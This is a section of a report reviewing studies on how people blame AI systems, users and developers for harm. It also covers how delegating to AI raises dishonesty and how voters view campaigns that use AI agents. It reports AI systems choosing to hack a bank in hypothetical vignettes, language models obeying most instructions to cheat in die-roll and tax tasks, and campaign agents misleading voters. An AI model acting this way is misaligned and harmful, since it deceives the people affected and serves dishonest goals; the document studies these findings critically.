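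## Experiments and surveys on blame, delegation and trust

An operator who blames the software gains little unless other people accept the excuse. Psychologists have tested whether people do by describing an AI system that caused harm and asking who was at fault. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind about an AI agent that contacts voters, so the closest evidence comes from experiments that used stories about bank hacking, censored news and unsafe videos. Other researchers have studied how people instruct software when they can gain from cheating, and what voters think of organisations that approach them through AI.

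### Blame for giving an order or only a goal

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants that a hack had cost a bank and its clients millions. In most versions of the story, an AI system did the hacking after talking to a user called Henry Brown, who wanted money to launch a political campaign. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not force them to blame the other less. Between 52 and 82 people read each version.

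| What happened | Blame on Brown | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Brown told the AI to get money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Brown only mentioned wanting funds, and the AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told Brown to hack the bank, and he did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told Brown to get money, and he chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

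People blamed Brown 37 points less when he gave the AI a goal and left the method to it. The 3,000 calls in the California example resemble this case because the campaign asked for more support and the agent chose to collect numbers. If people judged the calls as they judged the hacking, they would blame the campaign much less than if it had ordered the calls, but still a good deal.

The comparison is rough, because the AI in the story considered several options and picked a serious crime. An agent that gives the wrong election date has made a mistake, and people may blame software less for a mistake than for something that looks planned. It is hard to guess whether the campaign would then get more of the blame or everyone would get less.

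Participants also judged the human more harshly than the software. When Brown chose to hack after a vague request, he scored 94, while the AI scored 74 for the same choice. A campaign whose agent misbehaves might therefore face milder reactions than one whose staff do the same thing on their own initiative.

#### When a developer enters the story

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system even though its own tests showed that it could suggest attacks on banks. Participants gave Brown a blame score of 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. They thus blamed the company heavily even though it had never dealt with Brown's request.

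In the other version, Brown gave only a goal, and the developer had not tested the system properly. Participants blamed Brown less than when the story didn't mention a developer, even though in the new story he went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. But the developer was at fault in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether people would also blame a user less if the developer had been careful.

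Another experiment kept Brown as the only human but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the goal-only version, the blame assigned to Brown dropped from 50 to 28. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many components a story contains. Campaign products usually combine a vendor's software with another company's model, so describing one accurately might make the campaign look less guilty, even though its actions were the same.

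### Whether blaming the AI protects a company

How people assign blame depends partly on how researchers ask the question. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used cases based on real incidents, including one in which an AI system censored important news. In the first of three studies, 180 people had to divide 100% of the responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. The four parties did not include a customer, such as a campaign, so these figures can't show how much responsibility people would give one.

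Participants who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share of the blame and the company a smaller one. To test whether seeing a mind in the AI caused this shift, Joo described some of the AI systems as if they were people. In a story about a video service that showed violent clips to a three-year-old, one group read about "Tony", an AI that could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. This raised the AI's share from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. Both changes were only just statistically significant, in one-sided tests on 101 people.

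When Joo had people rate each party's blame separately, on a scale from 1 to 7, describing the AI as humanlike did not reduce the company's blame. The description raised the AI's score from 2.4 to 3.0, while the company's went from 5.6 to 6.0, a rise that could be due to chance. The earlier drop in the company's share may therefore have come from having people divide a fixed total, since any extra blame for the AI had to be taken from another party.

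The fixed-sum result is relevant to juries that apply California's comparative fault rule, because they also have to divide 100% of the fault. But software can't be liable, so jurors who wanted to blame the agent would have to assign its share to a person or a company.

People also disagree about whether a machine can be blamed at all, and averages hide this. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people who thought it could be blamed the AI about as much as its developer and user, while a smaller group who thought it couldn't gave the AI almost no blame. A campaign that blames its AI may therefore satisfy some voters and seem evasive to others.

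The evidence that an AI works as a scapegoat is weak. Brown was blamed less when the AI chose the method, but he had also done less, so people may have been judging his conduct rather than shifting blame to the AI. Naming a campaign's agent and giving it a personality, as Ashley's makers did in a small way, would probably draw a little more blame to the agent but barely reduce the blame on the campaign.

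### How vague instructions affect honesty

The blame experiments take the user's instructions as given. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people choose their instructions when they can profit from cheating.

In the simplest task, participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Among those who did the reporting themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to software in one of three ways. When they wrote down which number the software should report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they chose example data to train the software on, about 50% were honest. When they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. In a repeat where delegation was optional, the rates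 among those who delegated were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to cheat because they dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" makes the lie explicit, whereas setting a dial lets someone benefit without stating what the software should do.

A campaign that tells an agent to "raise support among undecided voters" sets a goal and leaves the method open, as did participants in the die-roll experiment who turned the dial towards profit. Those participants were asking for false reports, because there was no honest way to earn more from a given set of rolls. A campaign, however, can raise support with good arguments and correct information, so an open-ended instruction is not by itself evidence that it wanted voters deceived. The experiment fits better if a vendor offers a choice between keeping to approved facts and winning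 more people over, and the campaign picks the latter without asking how it works.

The results are less alarming when people give instructions in ordinary language, as operators of campaign agents mostly do. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die task, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of them, and did so no more often with software than with human assistants. A second task involved declaring earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted software to declare 83% of their income and human assistants 85%, a small but real difference.

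#### Obeying a dishonest instruction

The bigger difference was in how often the assistants complied. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The software carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are far older than those available to campaigns in late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date.

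A volunteer who gets a script with a false election date may refuse to read it, or tell a reporter. A campaign that replaces volunteers with software loses that check unless the vendor builds in a replacement. Köbis and colleagues found that general reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective than flatly prohibiting the specific act in a line added to the user's instructions. For outreach, that line could ban giving any election date that isn't in the official calendar.

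These findings are uncomfortable when read alongside Carro and Lagnado's results. In one experiment, people were more willing to profit from dishonesty when they left the method to a machine. In the other, onlookers blamed the user less when the user had left the method to a machine. A sponsor who wants a result but would rather not know how the agent gets it therefore has two reasons to keep the instructions short. American law adds a third reason wherever heavier penalties depend on knowledge, as triple damages for robocalls do.

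Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easier for people to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions. A vendor could follow this advice by asking each client to specify which methods the agent may use and by showing the client sample messages before launch. A campaign that had approved those samples would find it harder to claim later that it hadn't expected the agent's methods.

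### What voters think of the sponsor

Using an AI agent may reduce trust in the sponsor even when the agent breaks no rule. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) registered their predictions, then ran the same experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then imagined being contacted by a campaign on the other side of it. In the scenario, either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot gave information and answered questions, or used persuasion techniques to change the participant's mind.

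The table shows the average effect, on scales from 1 to 7, of using AI rather than a human and of persuading rather than informing.

| What people rated | AI, US | AI, UK | Persuading, US | Persuading, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
| Threat to their freedom | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
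| Intention to avoid such campaigns | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

*Not statistically significant.

Using AI worsened people's view of the organisation by about half a point, or roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation in both countries. This moderate effect was larger than the effect of trying to persuade people. Persuasion made people feel much more pressured, whereas they seem to object to AI mainly because they think campaigns shouldn't work this way.

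Although people disliked the use of AI, it made no measurable difference to whether they wanted to take part. Interest was low throughout, averaging 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK. A campaign that judges its agent by reply rates, as vendors encourage, could therefore lose trust without noticing.

The data did not support Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's prediction that AI would make persuasion even more objectionable. In the US, the effects of AI and persuasion added up. In the UK, they partly overlapped on four of the six measures, including people's view of the organisation. Using AI lowered that rating by about 0.63 points when the contact was informative and 0.33 when it was persuasive. People still thought worst of AI that tried to persuade them, but using a chatbot instead of a human would hurt a British group's image more if the group was only answering questions than if it was openly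 trying to change minds.

Participants were reacting to a paragraph of description, and a real exchange might go better or worse. The campaign always disagreed with the participant on something they cared about strongly, so a candidate's supporters might mind her chatbot less. Every description also said plainly that the contact was a chatbot, which bot disclosure laws require only in some cases. Voters who don't realise they are texting with software can't blame anyone for using it.

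Distrust is also not the same as blame. Someone could distrust a candidate for using a chatbot and still think the company that built it should be held responsible for its mistakes. The measure of people's views of the organisation did include the statement that organisations using the approach "should be publicly held accountable", and participants agreed with it more than with the statements about trust or harm to the cause. But the published averages combine the human and AI versions, and nothing went wrong in any version. Participants also had no vendor or developer to compare with the campaign.

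#### Deception without an electoral price

The loss of trust may not affect how people vote. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans, covering uses of AI from drafting content to deepfakes. People disliked deceptive uses most and saw them as breaking the norms of campaigning. Yet deceptive use did not significantly reduce a party's favourability among its supporters, its opponents or independents.

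Participants wanted stricter rules for AI instead, and some favoured a general ban on developing it. They reacted against the technology and the companies behind it, although a party had decided to deceive. Most Americans already have firm opinions of the two main parties, which may be why more bad news changed little. The organisation in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment had no name, so people could judge it only by its methods. A little-known group like Defend Our Courts may have more to lose from a scandal over its agent than a major party would.

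If voters don't punish parties for deliberate deception, they are unlikely to punish them for an AI agent's unintended mistake. In that case, public disapproval is a poor substitute for regulators and courts, at least in the United States.

### How much influence is at stake

Who is responsible for an AI agent matters more if the agent can change what people think and do. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI moved people's political attitudes 5.9 points further on a 100-point scale than professional canvassers did. People who could donate part of a £1 bonus gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than after a neutral chat. Earlier research cited in the paper found that conversations with AI can also lead people to sign petitions.

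The effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This decline matters less to a campaign that texts voters in the two weeks before an election. A bigger limit is that participants were paid and typically talked for 14 minutes, whereas most people who get a campaign's text never answer it.

The finding most relevant to responsibility is that participants' sense of whether their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner told them was inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Participants in the blame experiments knew what had gone wrong because the story described it, but a voter who has been misled usually doesn't know it and so has no reason to look for someone to blame. Those who build and deploy an agent are therefore responsible for checking what it tells people, whatever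 the public thinks of them.

### Public blame and fair blame

The blame experiments and the trust surveys used different methods and measured different things, but both found that participants still judged the people behind an AI. They blamed users, developers and companies even when the software had made the decision, and they thought less of an organisation for using it. Carro and Lagnado therefore interpret their results as running counter to the responsibility gap.

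That conclusion goes too far. The gap concerns whether anyone deserves blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it, as Danaher feared they would. A high score for the developer shows that the public would look for a human to blame, but not whether they would be right to do so.

The scores also seem to follow details that shouldn't matter. Brown's blame score fell by more than 20 points when the story split the software into two parts, although his actions were the same. Participants blamed an AI system more after reading about its hobbies. Brown scored 49 when he merely mentioned wanting money, almost the same as when he told the AI to get it. Many participants were probably unsure and chose the middle of the scale, though they may have seen no difference between a remark and a request.

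Public blame still matters in practice. Jurors may have to decide whether a vendor or a campaign took reasonable care, and they will bring the same intuitions to that decision. Lawmakers also respond to public anger. Some of the public's judgments also look sound, such as the view that ordering a wrong is worse than failing to foresee it, or that a company that ignores its own test results shares the blame for what follows. But these judgments are convincing because of the reasons behind them, which would hold even if a survey had found the opposite.

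None of the blame experiments included a vendor. In the wrong-date case, the vendor could have prevented the error most easily, but it is probably the company voters are least likely to have heard of. Nobody has tested how much people would blame the vendor compared with a candidate whose name was on the message.
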